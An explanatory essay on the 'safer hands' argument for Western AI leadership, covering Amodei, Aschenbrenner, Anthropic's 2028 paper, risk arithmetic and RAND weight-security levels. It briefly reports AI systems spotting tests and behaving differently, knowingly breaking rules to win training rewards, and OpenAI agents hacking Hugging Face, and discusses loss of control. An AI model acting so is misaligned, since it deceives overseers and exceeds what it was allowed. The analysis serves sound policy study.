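# The "safer hands" argument for Western AI leadership and its critics

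## What is the safer-hands argument, and who makes it?

The safer-hands argument is the claim that frontier AI, the most capable AI of its time, is less dangerous if Western developers build and control it before their rivals do. Those rivals are nearly always Chinese. Since 2024 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, have each made a version of the argument, usually while asking the US government for tighter limits on chip sales to China, more data centres, or help against espionage. Critics answer that the claim serves the interests of the people who make it, that it flatters the West, or that the effort to stay ahead cancels any safety benefit of a Western lead.

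### Models, chips and companies

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers train one by processing enormous amounts of text and other data on specialised chips. This produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without repeating the work and spending that produced it.

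The big American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet. If a developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can run the open-weight model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Secrecy protects a model only partly, because a competitor can copy some of a closed model's abilities by training its own model on the closed model's answers, a technique called distillation.

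All this takes vast computing power, which the industry calls "compute". The United States and its allies dominate the supply chain for the best chips. Nvidia in California designs them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print them. The US government uses that position to impose export controls, which restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machinery for making them.

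Four American companies often come up in this debate: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis; and Meta, led by Mark Zuckerberg. The main Chinese companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which makes AI chips. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights. Axios, in *AI's manifesto war* (2026), called Kimi K3 a "double shock" to Washington because it performed at the frontier level and anyone could download it.

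"Western" is a loose term here, because the safer hands are in practice those of a few American companies and the US government, whose laws bind them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the argument's best-known advocates, placed the leading labs in San Francisco and London in his book-length *Situational Awareness* (2024), though the London lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. In its policy paper *2028* (2026), Anthropic prefers the term "democracies" and includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands for their part in making chips, but in the future it hopes for, every frontier lab is in the United States.

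### The premises

The argument's holders write essays and op-eds, so the steps have to be pulled out of them. They come to roughly this:

1. AI far more capable than today's will arrive within a few years. (A factual claim: a forecast.)
2. Someone will build it, even if a particular company or country holds back. (Factual: a prediction about what others would do.)
3. Whoever builds it first gains influence that lasts. (Factual.)
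4. It is less dangerous in the hands of Western developers than in those of their rivals. (Partly factual, since competence and conduct leave evidence. Partly a value judgement about which harms count for most.)
5. Western developers should therefore stay ahead, and their governments should help them. (A value judgement that leans on everything above it.)

Aschenbrenner expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex intellectual work at least as well as people, as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, thought the assumptions behind that date needed more scrutiny. Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios previewed in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at once. He thought it could be one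 or two years away, or considerably further. The date matters to the argument because a lead in chips is temporary, and today's lead might well be gone if powerful AI took twenty years to arrive. Amodei puts China several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period to fall within those years.

The safer-hands argument depends on a prediction that others will build powerful AI regardless. Amodei thinks it is so simple to build, given enough data and computing power, that if one company abstained, others would get there nearly as fast. He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Aschenbrenner adds a reason to distrust treaties. The arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating, but a government that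 broke an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months were enough. His view of China is more a planning assumption than a finding. He conceded in 2024 that Beijing might stifle AI with regulation, and he doubted that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) had yet grasped what AGI would mean, though he expected it to do so as American capabilities and spending grew. If he is right, China's effort depends partly on how fast the West moves. Chinese labs have since come close to the frontier, but nobody has tested whether they would continue if the West stopped.

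The belief in lasting influence comes in a strong version and a weak one. The strong version goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recounts that he coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner illustrates it with the Gulf War of 1991, where he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in a hundred hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, could be as decisive. For the comparison to hold, AI would have to speed up military research seven to thirty times, and the new weapons would have to be deployed at a similar pace. He grants that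 unknown frictions could slow things down. Amodei describes a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leader's advantage may grow.

Anthropic's 2026 paper is milder on this point. The company objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead describes a continuing contest over who sets the rules. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* goes further, arguing that either country is unlikely to hold a lead large enough to spread its values unchallenged for long. If the milder view is right, leading still matters, but coming second would not be a catastrophe, so the case for taking large risks to come first is weaker.

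The argument depends mostly on the safety gap, the assumed difference in risk between a Western developer and a rival holding an equally capable model. Amodei points to the Chinese government's record, above all the surveillance of Uyghurs. He also argues that dictators have always been limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, since people sometimes refuse, and that AI might remove this limit. Aschenbrenner appeals to the same record but denies that his case is simply that Western values are better. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants the technology to stay in societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes. He also fears that a Chinese effort would skip precautions that an American one would take.

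Both men also argue that a large lead would give developers time to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner writes that a developer two years ahead could pause for six months during the most dangerous phase, or devote much of its computing power to safety research, while a developer two months ahead could do neither. Amodei likewise describes a buffer that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully. This reasoning would favour any front-runner with a comfortable lead, including a Chinese one, unless one already believes that Western developers would use the time better.

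The conclusion also assumes that whatever the West does to stay ahead adds less danger than its safer development of AI removes. Amodei comes close to conceding the difficulty when he writes of a "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and keeping democracies ahead.

### Its main statements, 2024–2026

Aschenbrenner published his essay on June 4, 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, and by that September Aschenbrenner (2024) described himself as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. He wanted much stricter security at the labs, the largest computing clusters built in the United States, and close cooperation between the labs and the military. Once it became clear that the United States would win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a regime to stop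 the technology from spreading. He modeled this plan on the nuclear non-proliferation system, which he says American power backed.

Seven weeks later Altman put a shorter version in the Washington Post. He described a choice between a world in which America and its allies spread AI's benefits and one in which authoritarian governments use it to extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). He asked for better security, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He complained to Axios (2024) that Washington and the state governments were not taking the matter seriously enough. The dangers he described were forms of misuse, such as cyberweapons and governments forcing companies to hand over user data.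 GZERO Media said in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that the argument was not new, though the policy requests were more detailed than before.

Amodei has developed the argument furthest. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain and deny adversaries its key parts. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his proposal to use "robust military superiority" as a stick and shared benefits for countries that joined as a carrot. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars* that the plan was contrary to America's own security interests because only the machines would win an AGI race between the United States and China.

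In January 2025 DeepSeek came near the performance of American frontier models at lower cost, and many readers concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were more important than before. He reasoned that AI smarter than nearly all humans would need millions of chips, and that if China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a time. The post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* singled out that last prediction as seemingly wrong.

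Amodei's 2026 essays qualify the argument in ways that make it harder to dismiss. When he ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power, he puts the CCP first and democracies second, and he also lists AI companies, including his own. He would arm democracies with AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. *Policy on the AI Exponential* accordingly proposes a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, an end to the government's bulk purchase of personal data, and compulsory outside testing of frontier models, with a power for the state to block their release. This version of the argument depends on legal limits on Western governments and companies, which the United States has mostly not passed.

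### Anthropic's two scenarios

"2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership", which Anthropic published on May 14, 2026, is the most complete statement of the safer-hands argument by a company. Anthropic has a direct commercial stake in what the paper recommends.

Anthropic's paper opens with the claim that the United States and its allies are far ahead in compute. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet Anthropic estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by only "several months" or somewhat more, though it calls this estimate uncertain. It credits Chinese labs with world-class talent and attributes the rest of their success to their access to American chips and to distillation. Smugglers bring chips into China, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with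 diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chinese companies also rent advanced chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to cover remote access as well, but the Senate had not done so when the paper came out. Anthropic says Chinese labs carry out distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

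Anthropic argues that if Washington stopped both, democracies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Aschenbrenner wanted a "healthy lead" of about that size, but the present gap is closer to the one he feared.

In the favourable scenario for 2028, Congress and the administration have acted. American models are one to two years ahead, and their lead is growing. A US lab releases a much more capable model, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, democracies write the rules, and Beijing has reason to bargain. In the unfavourable scenario, Washington has let the leaks continue or loosened its controls. Chinese models trail by a few months, but Beijing uses them faster in its economy and army, and sells cheap, adequate systems across the poorer half of the world. Chinese hackers gain further access to critical infrastructure.

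Anthropic makes several safety arguments for an American lead. It expects a Chinese government with frontier AI to automate repression and export the tools to do it. It thinks Chinese labs' safety precautions lag behind those of American labs. It also warns that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they go best when America is well ahead, but it gives no example of a past lead helping such talks.

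Anthropic presents the two scenarios as illustrations, but the choice of these two is itself an argument, because they pair good policy with a good outcome and bad policy with a bad one. Anthropic doesn't include a scenario in which the controls tighten and China catches up anyway. It also leaves out the possibility that America keeps its lead and then loses control of a system or turns it on its own citizens, although Amodei treats both of those dangers as serious in his essays.

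The diagnosis is also in tension with the premise that others would build powerful AI regardless. If Chinese labs keep pace by using American chips and copying American models, a slowdown in America would slow them too, at least for a while. Amodei's claim that authoritarian countries "would simply keep going" may still hold over a longer period, but the paper is evidence that they would go more slowly. Anthropic also wrote in the paper, in May, that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from releasing their best models openly, but Kimi K3 came out with open weights that summer.

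### The company-level ancestor

An older argument about companies shares the premise that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, and concludes that it is better to have a developer at the frontier that cares about safety. Tegmark describes a camp of AI safety advocates who reason this way. In his account, they believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that their own group, often a company, had therefore better be the one to build it. Anthropic, which Amodei and others founded after leaving OpenAI, is the obvious example. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, the interviewer introduced Anthropic as a "mission-first" corporation, then asked Amodei what he would say to a cynic who thought the mission was marketing.

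That reasoning compares developers regardless of nationality, so it could justify a careful lab in Hangzhou as readily as one in San Francisco, and it doesn't require export controls. It is also in slight tension with the national argument, which puts all Western developers on the same side, because a founder who starts a safer company believes some of those developers are not safe enough. Amodei tries to resolve this through law. He argues that companies within the democracies can race under common rules enforced by a government, while no comparable authority governs the United States and China. His answer depends on the quality of those rules, and he himself complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest ones.

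### Those who want the lead for other reasons

Many people want America to lead in AI without believing that American AI is safer. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan makes exporting the American "technology stack", its chips and models together, a policy goal. Military analysts care about the balance of forces. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, reports that the American and Chinese governments both see AI as potentially decisive for future military advantage, and the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race* focuses on scouting and targeting. Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema, whom AI Frontiers quotes, wanted to make sure that American values became the world's. Even Amodei has argued on such grounds. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), which he wrote for the incoming administration with Matt Pottinger, a former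 deputy national security adviser, opens with national security and a "historic advantage" for the free world.

These people could still favour American leadership if American labs turned out to be no safer than Chinese ones. A general who wants better targeting, for example, would still want it if American labs were careless or Chinese ones careful. They also disagree with the safety camp about what to do with the lead. A government that wants American technology everywhere has a reason to sell chips abroad, but Amodei compares selling them to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, got Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to back a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". According to Axios, three days after Huang set out his case, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing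 and for tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China build open-weight models.

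## What does "safer" mean?

"Safer" can mean that a developer is better at controlling its models, that the people in charge are less willing to use them to do harm, or that outsiders are better able to catch and correct problems. Supporters of the safer-hands argument seldom say which they mean. A developer can be safer in one of these senses and less safe in another, so evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

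### Competence, intent and accountability

Alignment competence is a developer's ability to make a model do what the developer intends and to keep it under control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review backed by about 30 countries, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. Evidence of a lab's competence includes what it tests for before releasing a model, how the model behaves afterwards, and whether staff notice trouble in time to stop it. Good test results are weaker evidence than they look. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

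Misuse intent is the willingness of whoever controls a model to use it for repression, aggression or other harm. The evidence is mostly political: how a government has treated its own citizens and its neighbours, what its armed forces buy, and what it has asked AI companies to do. Amodei distinguishes terrorists who use a model to cause destruction from governments or companies that use AI to seize power. Only the danger of a power grab depends on the owner's intentions. Keeping terrorists from using a model depends on its safeguards, so it belongs under competence.

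Political accountability is the power of courts, voters, regulators, the press and other outsiders to detect and correct what a developer or government does with AI. It is better judged by whether outsiders have found and ended abuses, and how quickly, than by what a constitution says. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, a lab might lose control of a model while a regulator could still make the lab shut down its data centres. Accountability can therefore make up for some failures of competence, if there is still time to act.

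### How advocates move between the three

Anthropic's "2028" paper makes all three claims. It says the political systems in which companies build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for it, and that those rules will affect how safe AI is, "whose security it protects" and "whose interests it ultimately serves". These are separate questions, because a model could obey its operators perfectly and still serve terrible interests.

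The paper begins with repression, which Anthropic fears AI will automate "on a far greater scale". This is an argument about intent to misuse AI. Anthropic then turns to war, where it expects a regime to deploy a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". Any army with the model could do the same, so the argument also needs a premise about which army one would rather see ahead. Anthropic discusses competence only after these two arguments. It grants that more Chinese researchers now worry about AI safety, but says this "has not translated into safety practices on par with labs in the US".

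Even the evidence on competence is incomplete. The two tests Anthropic cites measured how often a DeepSeek model and a Kimi model complied with malicious or weapons-related requests. The results help show whether outsiders could misuse a model, but they are little evidence of whether the lab could stop a system that resisted being switched off.

Anthropic could fairly reply that these are separate reasons for the same conclusion, and that having several makes the argument stronger. But each reason then needs its own evidence. The surveillance of Uyghurs is strong evidence about the Chinese government's intentions, but almost no evidence about whether Alibaba can control its models. The paper's warning about a close race applies to companies in both countries, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

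Amodei separates the dangers more clearly in his own essay. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks whether it might itself be hostile before he asks who might misuse it. He ranks the actors he fears, with the Chinese Communist Party at the top, in the chapter on seizing power. In the chapter on AI systems that act against people's wishes, he compares training a model to growing something rather than building it, and he says that misaligned behaviour has already appeared in tests of Anthropic's own models.

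### How they come apart

A careful developer may answer to a government that wants to use its models differently. In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the US Department of Defense, and Claude became the first frontier model cleared for the government's classified networks, according to a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic prohibited mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The centre, which is part of a Chinese state university, treats these limits as a way to make a military partnership look more acceptable. Even if that reading is wrong, a company has little reason to set such limits unless it thinks its government might exceed them. The surveillance limit also protects only Americans.

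Competence can even make an abusive owner more dangerous, because a model that reliably does what its operators want is more useful to operators with bad aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, but they also want good governance, which no lab can supply alone.

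Good intentions don't guarantee control either. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of the rewards used to train them. Their examples include the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack can count as a failure of control even if OpenAI didn't want it to happen.

An accountable government can also be slow. The bill to stop Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad had still not passed the Senate four months after the House passed it. A ruling party that tolerates no rivals might move much faster against an AI system that escaped control, because it would see the system as a threat to its own power. But the party could also silence an engineer who tried to warn the public.

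### Which danger is worse?

The choice between a careful developer and a well-meaning one depends partly on how hard AI is to control. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contrasted two frames in his 2021 essay *How to make the best of the most important century?* In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that everybody loses because somebody rushed. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who gets powerful AI first. The harder people expect alignment to be, the more they tend to favour caution. Karnofsky gave serious weight to both frames, but he feared that competition would prevail by default, partly because people are overconfident about who the "good guys" are.

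The table compares two imaginary developers, a hasty one with a decent owner and a cautious one with a ruthless owner. All the numbers are invented.

| | Chance of losing control | Chance of serious misuse if control holds | Chance of either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If AI is easy to control** | | | |
| Hasty developer, decent owner | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Cautious developer, ruthless owner | 1% | 40% | 41% |
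| **If AI is hard to control** | | | |
| Hasty developer, decent owner | 80% | 5% | 81% |
| Cautious developer, ruthless owner | 50% | 40% | 70% |

The last column adds the chance of losing control to the chance of keeping it and then misusing the system. In the bottom row, the developer loses control half the time and the owner misuses the system in 40% of the remaining half, so the total is 50% plus 20%, or 70%. The owners are the same in both halves of the table. The decent owner is much the better choice if AI is easy to control, but the order reverses if it is hard to control, because the hasty developer rarely keeps control long enough for its owner's decency to matter.

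In the extreme case where nobody can control the system, both developers reach 100% and it doesn't matter which one builds it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) takes roughly this position on superintelligence. It argues that companies that see themselves as responsible stewards and nations that see themselves as necessary guardians are both wrong, because no human institution could reliably control such a system. On that view, the only useful precaution is not to build it.

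Supporters of the safer-hands argument would object to the choice of developers. They think Western labs are both more careful and better-intentioned, so choosing them involves no trade-off between the two. If AI is hard to control, the chance of disaster is about 53% with a cautious developer and a decent owner, compared with 88% with a hasty developer and a ruthless owner. If supporters are right about the labs, the Western developer is clearly preferable, but its lower risk is a reason to build the system only if the rival would otherwise build it.

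The table also counts the two disasters as equally bad, which is a value judgement. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. A government that thinks Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%. But if it thinks Chinese dominance is only a quarter as bad, and that China would run the same 10% risk of losing control, it should hold back. If extinction counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 10 from building and 6.5 from holding back.

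People have disagreed about this trade-off since the first atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind with a test that might burn up the atmosphere. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The example also assumes that superintelligence under American control would do no harm, which Katzke and Futerman themselves dispute. They argue that whoever commanded a system able to defeat foreign armies would have the same advantage over other Americans, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed.

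Fear of losing control of AI can change what people want from policy. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, the blogger Zvi (2025) disagrees with putting victory over China ahead of human survival, though he finds the choice understandable. He still wants tight limits on chip exports. Thane Ruthenis, who replied to him, thought little of the argument that American companies are more safety-conscious and easier to reform. Ruthenis would rather have about three more years before AGI arrives, even if American mistakes caused the delay.

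There is no agreed estimate of how difficult alignment is. Karnofsky cited an informal survey, sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, that asked how likely alignment failures were to ruin much of the future's value. Some answered less than 5% and others more than 95%. The survey is old, but when specialists differ this widely, two well-informed people can accept the same facts about China and America and still disagree about whose hands are safer.

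### Companies, governments and political systems

The answer also depends on whether one compares companies or governments. Anthropic moves from the first to the second when it says that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like its own Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party would have had first access to a system that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. This claim depends on how firmly the Chinese state controls its companies. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, grants it "some validity", because China's rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a lab to share what it found. But he also cites a study according to which the rules are unclear about who must report and the responsible ministry may be unable to cope with the volume of reports.

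The company that builds a model and the company that runs it may also be in different countries. Ding points out that Perplexity, an American company, lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and used to offer a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to remove censorship. In such cases, the Chinese developer's competence still matters a good deal, but the Chinese government's intentions matter much less.

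Judging a government is also different from judging its political system. Rendall and colleagues criticize the Trump administration for seeking "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Someone could accept that criticism and still prefer the American system, because voters can replace an administration, while Chinese citizens cannot replace the Communist Party. This is probably the strongest ground for the safer-hands argument, since it doesn't require American leaders to be wise or kind. But it assumes that elections and courts will keep working once somebody has superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on it could empower dictators at home.

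The danger may come from a single lab, but comparisons between countries often use averages. Anthropic, for example, reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, which describes the field as a whole. The risk of losing control depends more on how the strongest lab behaves. In America too, a high average would be little comfort if the least careful company were in front. Rendall and colleagues think this is a real possibility, because AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. Talent and chips also matter, so the least careful lab won't always win, but there is no reason to assume that the leader is typical.

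Having several labs near the frontier makes this worse. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose five labs each have a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%. Compulsory testing of the kind Amodei proposes could lower that figure by stopping a lab that misjudged its model, which good practice at the other labs would not do.

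## Does the case for extreme model security depend on a safety gap?

A thief who copied a lab's model weights would have a frontier model without needing the lab's talent, chips or money. Supporters of the safer-hands argument therefore want American labs to spend heavily on guarding their weights against the Chinese state. A good part of the case for this spending doesn't depend on China being less safe, because a second holder adds risk even if it is as careful as the first. How large a part depends on how soon China would catch up without stealing anything, and on whether both holders would fail for the same reasons.

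### The five security levels

Most of the debate uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts for the report. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the class of attacker that a system can probably withstand. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, lists the resources of each class.

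| Level | Attacker | Budget | Time and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Months, about 10 people |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies in their ordinary operations | Up to $10 million | A year, about 100 people |
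| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Years, about 1,000 people |

RAND counted 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-ins. A lab has to guard against all of them and protect every copy of the weights, since an attacker can steal whichever copy is least secure. At SL5, the weights are on a network with no outside connection, and nobody is allowed near them unsupervised. All hardware and software comes from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable supplier, and the lab maintains eight independent layers of security.

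RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the latter are right, extreme security would give little protection against China, however dangerous China may be.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since worked on making the top level achievable. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its draft standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes sealed "weight enclaves" that run only approved code. The connection out of an enclave is physically limited, so an intruder who beat every other defence still could not get the weights out through it. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted drives. The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch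 to SL5 within six months of deciding to. To meet that goal, labs would need to start now on work that takes years, such as secure buildings and new chip designs.

Labs don't publish where they stand on this scale. In a May 2025 talk (*Security*), Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much further behind. In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 and Google perhaps at SL3. Both are outsiders' estimates and are now well over a year old.

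The companies' own statements were not much more encouraging. Situational Awareness reports that in 2024 Google DeepMind admitted that it was at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later published an essay by one of RAND's authors on what the companies had promised. At that time, DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

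### What the highest level would cost

The IFP essay says that full-scale SL5 data centres would need "tens of billions in funding", and it proposes that the government own them. Its plan would start with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train new ones. Companies are unlikely to pay for this themselves. A lab pays for all of its security but suffers only part of the harm if its weights leak, and it falls behind competitors that spend less.

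The slowdown in research is harder to measure, and estimates of it are mostly impressions. *Implications of the AI security gap*, by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that people in the field strongly underestimate it. Researchers would wait for permission to run experiments or use tools, see fewer results from other teams, and be unable to export large amounts of data because the data might reveal something about the weights. Safety research might suffer more than other work, because much of it involves testing how the newest model responds, which requires wide access. Strict security could therefore make it harder for the owner to keep control of its own model. The paper still calls the slowdown "a minimal price to pay" for anyone building something so dangerous.

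Thiergart wants labs to be capable of SL5, but she thinks that dividing up information as strictly as American secret programmes do would carry "prohibitive productivity costs". She also doubts that many engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The draft standard therefore allows offices in cities like San Francisco, connected by encrypted lines, but says it is unclear whether such lines can withstand attacks by a state. If they can't, training one model across several distant data centres may become impractical.

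### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner most fears a theft just as AI begins to automate AI research. Even if China had been far behind, it could use the stolen model to do the same, and the American lead would vanish. He fears that the Chinese government would then skip precautions and that the Americans would rush too, because they would have lost their margin for caution. Only the fear about skipped precautions assumes a safety gap. The Americans would feel the same pressure to rush if the rival that stole the model were perfectly careful, provided they thought it might pull ahead.

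Labs object that strict security would slow them down. Aschenbrenner replies that the country is better off working at 90% of full speed and keeping its lead than losing the whole lead to theft. He adds that the government will eventually insist on strict security, and that imposing it suddenly would slow research more than building it up gradually.

The comparison between 90% and nothing is too simple, because it treats theft as certain without strict security and impossible with it. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme on security, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would cut the chance of theft below 10%.

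The comparison also leaves out the size of the lead. A lab that works at 90% speed for two years loses about 2.4 months of progress. If the lead is 12 months and a theft would wipe it out, even perfect security is worth that delay only if the chance of theft would otherwise be above 20%. With a lead of four months, the chance would have to be above 60%. The 10% slowdown is Aschenbrenner's example, not a measurement, but the arithmetic shows how much his reply depends on a large lead. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, while Anthropic estimated in 2026 that the lead was several months or somewhat more.

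Aschenbrenner's historical example is graphite. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor. The next year Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, got the measurement wrong, and the German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. But the physicists who wanted secrecy were afraid of what the Nazis would do with a bomb, and they would have wanted secrecy just as much if German laboratories had been very careful. In the terms used earlier, they were worried about misuse intent, and evidence that Chinese engineers are careful would not answer the equivalent worry about China.

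### A simple model of theft

Let h be the chance that the owner causes a catastrophe while it alone has the model, whether by losing control of it or by misusing it. After a theft the owner has lost its lead and hurries, so its chance becomes h′. The thief's chance is r. If the two risks are independent, meaning that failure by one holder makes failure by the other neither more nor less likely, the chance that both avoid catastrophe is (1 − h′)(1 − r). The theft therefore adds this much risk:

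1 − (1 − h′)(1 − r) − h

Suppose, for illustration, that theft raises the owner's risk of catastrophe from 5% (h) to 7% (h′). If the thief's risk is also 5%, the chance that both avoid catastrophe is 0.93 × 0.95, or 88.35%. The total risk is then 11.65%, so the theft adds 6.65 percentage points. If the thief's risk is 15%, the theft adds 15.95 points. Preventing theft by an equally careful rival therefore averts about 40% as much risk as preventing theft by one three times as dangerous.

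Even that may understate the risk from a careful thief, who would presumably be hurrying too. If both sides run a 7% risk, the theft adds 8.51 percentage points of risk.

| Thief's risk | Points added if the risks are independent | Points added if the failures overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 5% | 6.65 | 2 |
| 7% | 8.51 | 2 |
| 15% | 15.95 | 10 |

The last column drops the assumption that the two holders' failures are independent. That assumption is doubtful because the thief runs an exact copy of the owner's model. If the model has a hidden tendency to turn on its operators, it may do so in both places. In the extreme case, the safer holder fails only when the more dangerous one fails too, so the total risk is the larger of their two risks. The equally careful thief then adds only the 2 points that come from the owner's haste, while the careless one still adds 10. So the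 safety gap matters much more if the main danger is a flaw in the model. Misuse is more likely to be independent because the two governments make their own decisions, though each will react to the other.

One could also argue that a theft makes the owner less dangerous, because a second holder might deter it from abusing its power. If each holder then posed a 2% risk, the total would be about 4%, less than the owner's original 5%, so the theft would have made the world slightly safer. Aschenbrenner expects the opposite because he thinks the risk of self-destruction is greatest in a neck-and-neck race. The model can't settle this disagreement because the answer is one of its inputs, h′.

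Without a safety gap, the argument for security also no longer favors Western labs. If it is dangerous for any second group to have a model, Chinese labs should guard their best models from American spies just as closely. Someone who wants SL5 only for American labs is still assuming a safety gap.

### When the rival is close behind

In the model so far, the rival can get the capability only by stealing it. Suppose instead that the rival has an 80% chance of developing it independently before the danger has passed, and that this would add as much risk as a theft. Perfect security then prevents only a fifth of the added risk. Its value falls from 6.65 points to 1.33 with an equally careful rival, and from 15.95 to 3.19 with the more dangerous one.

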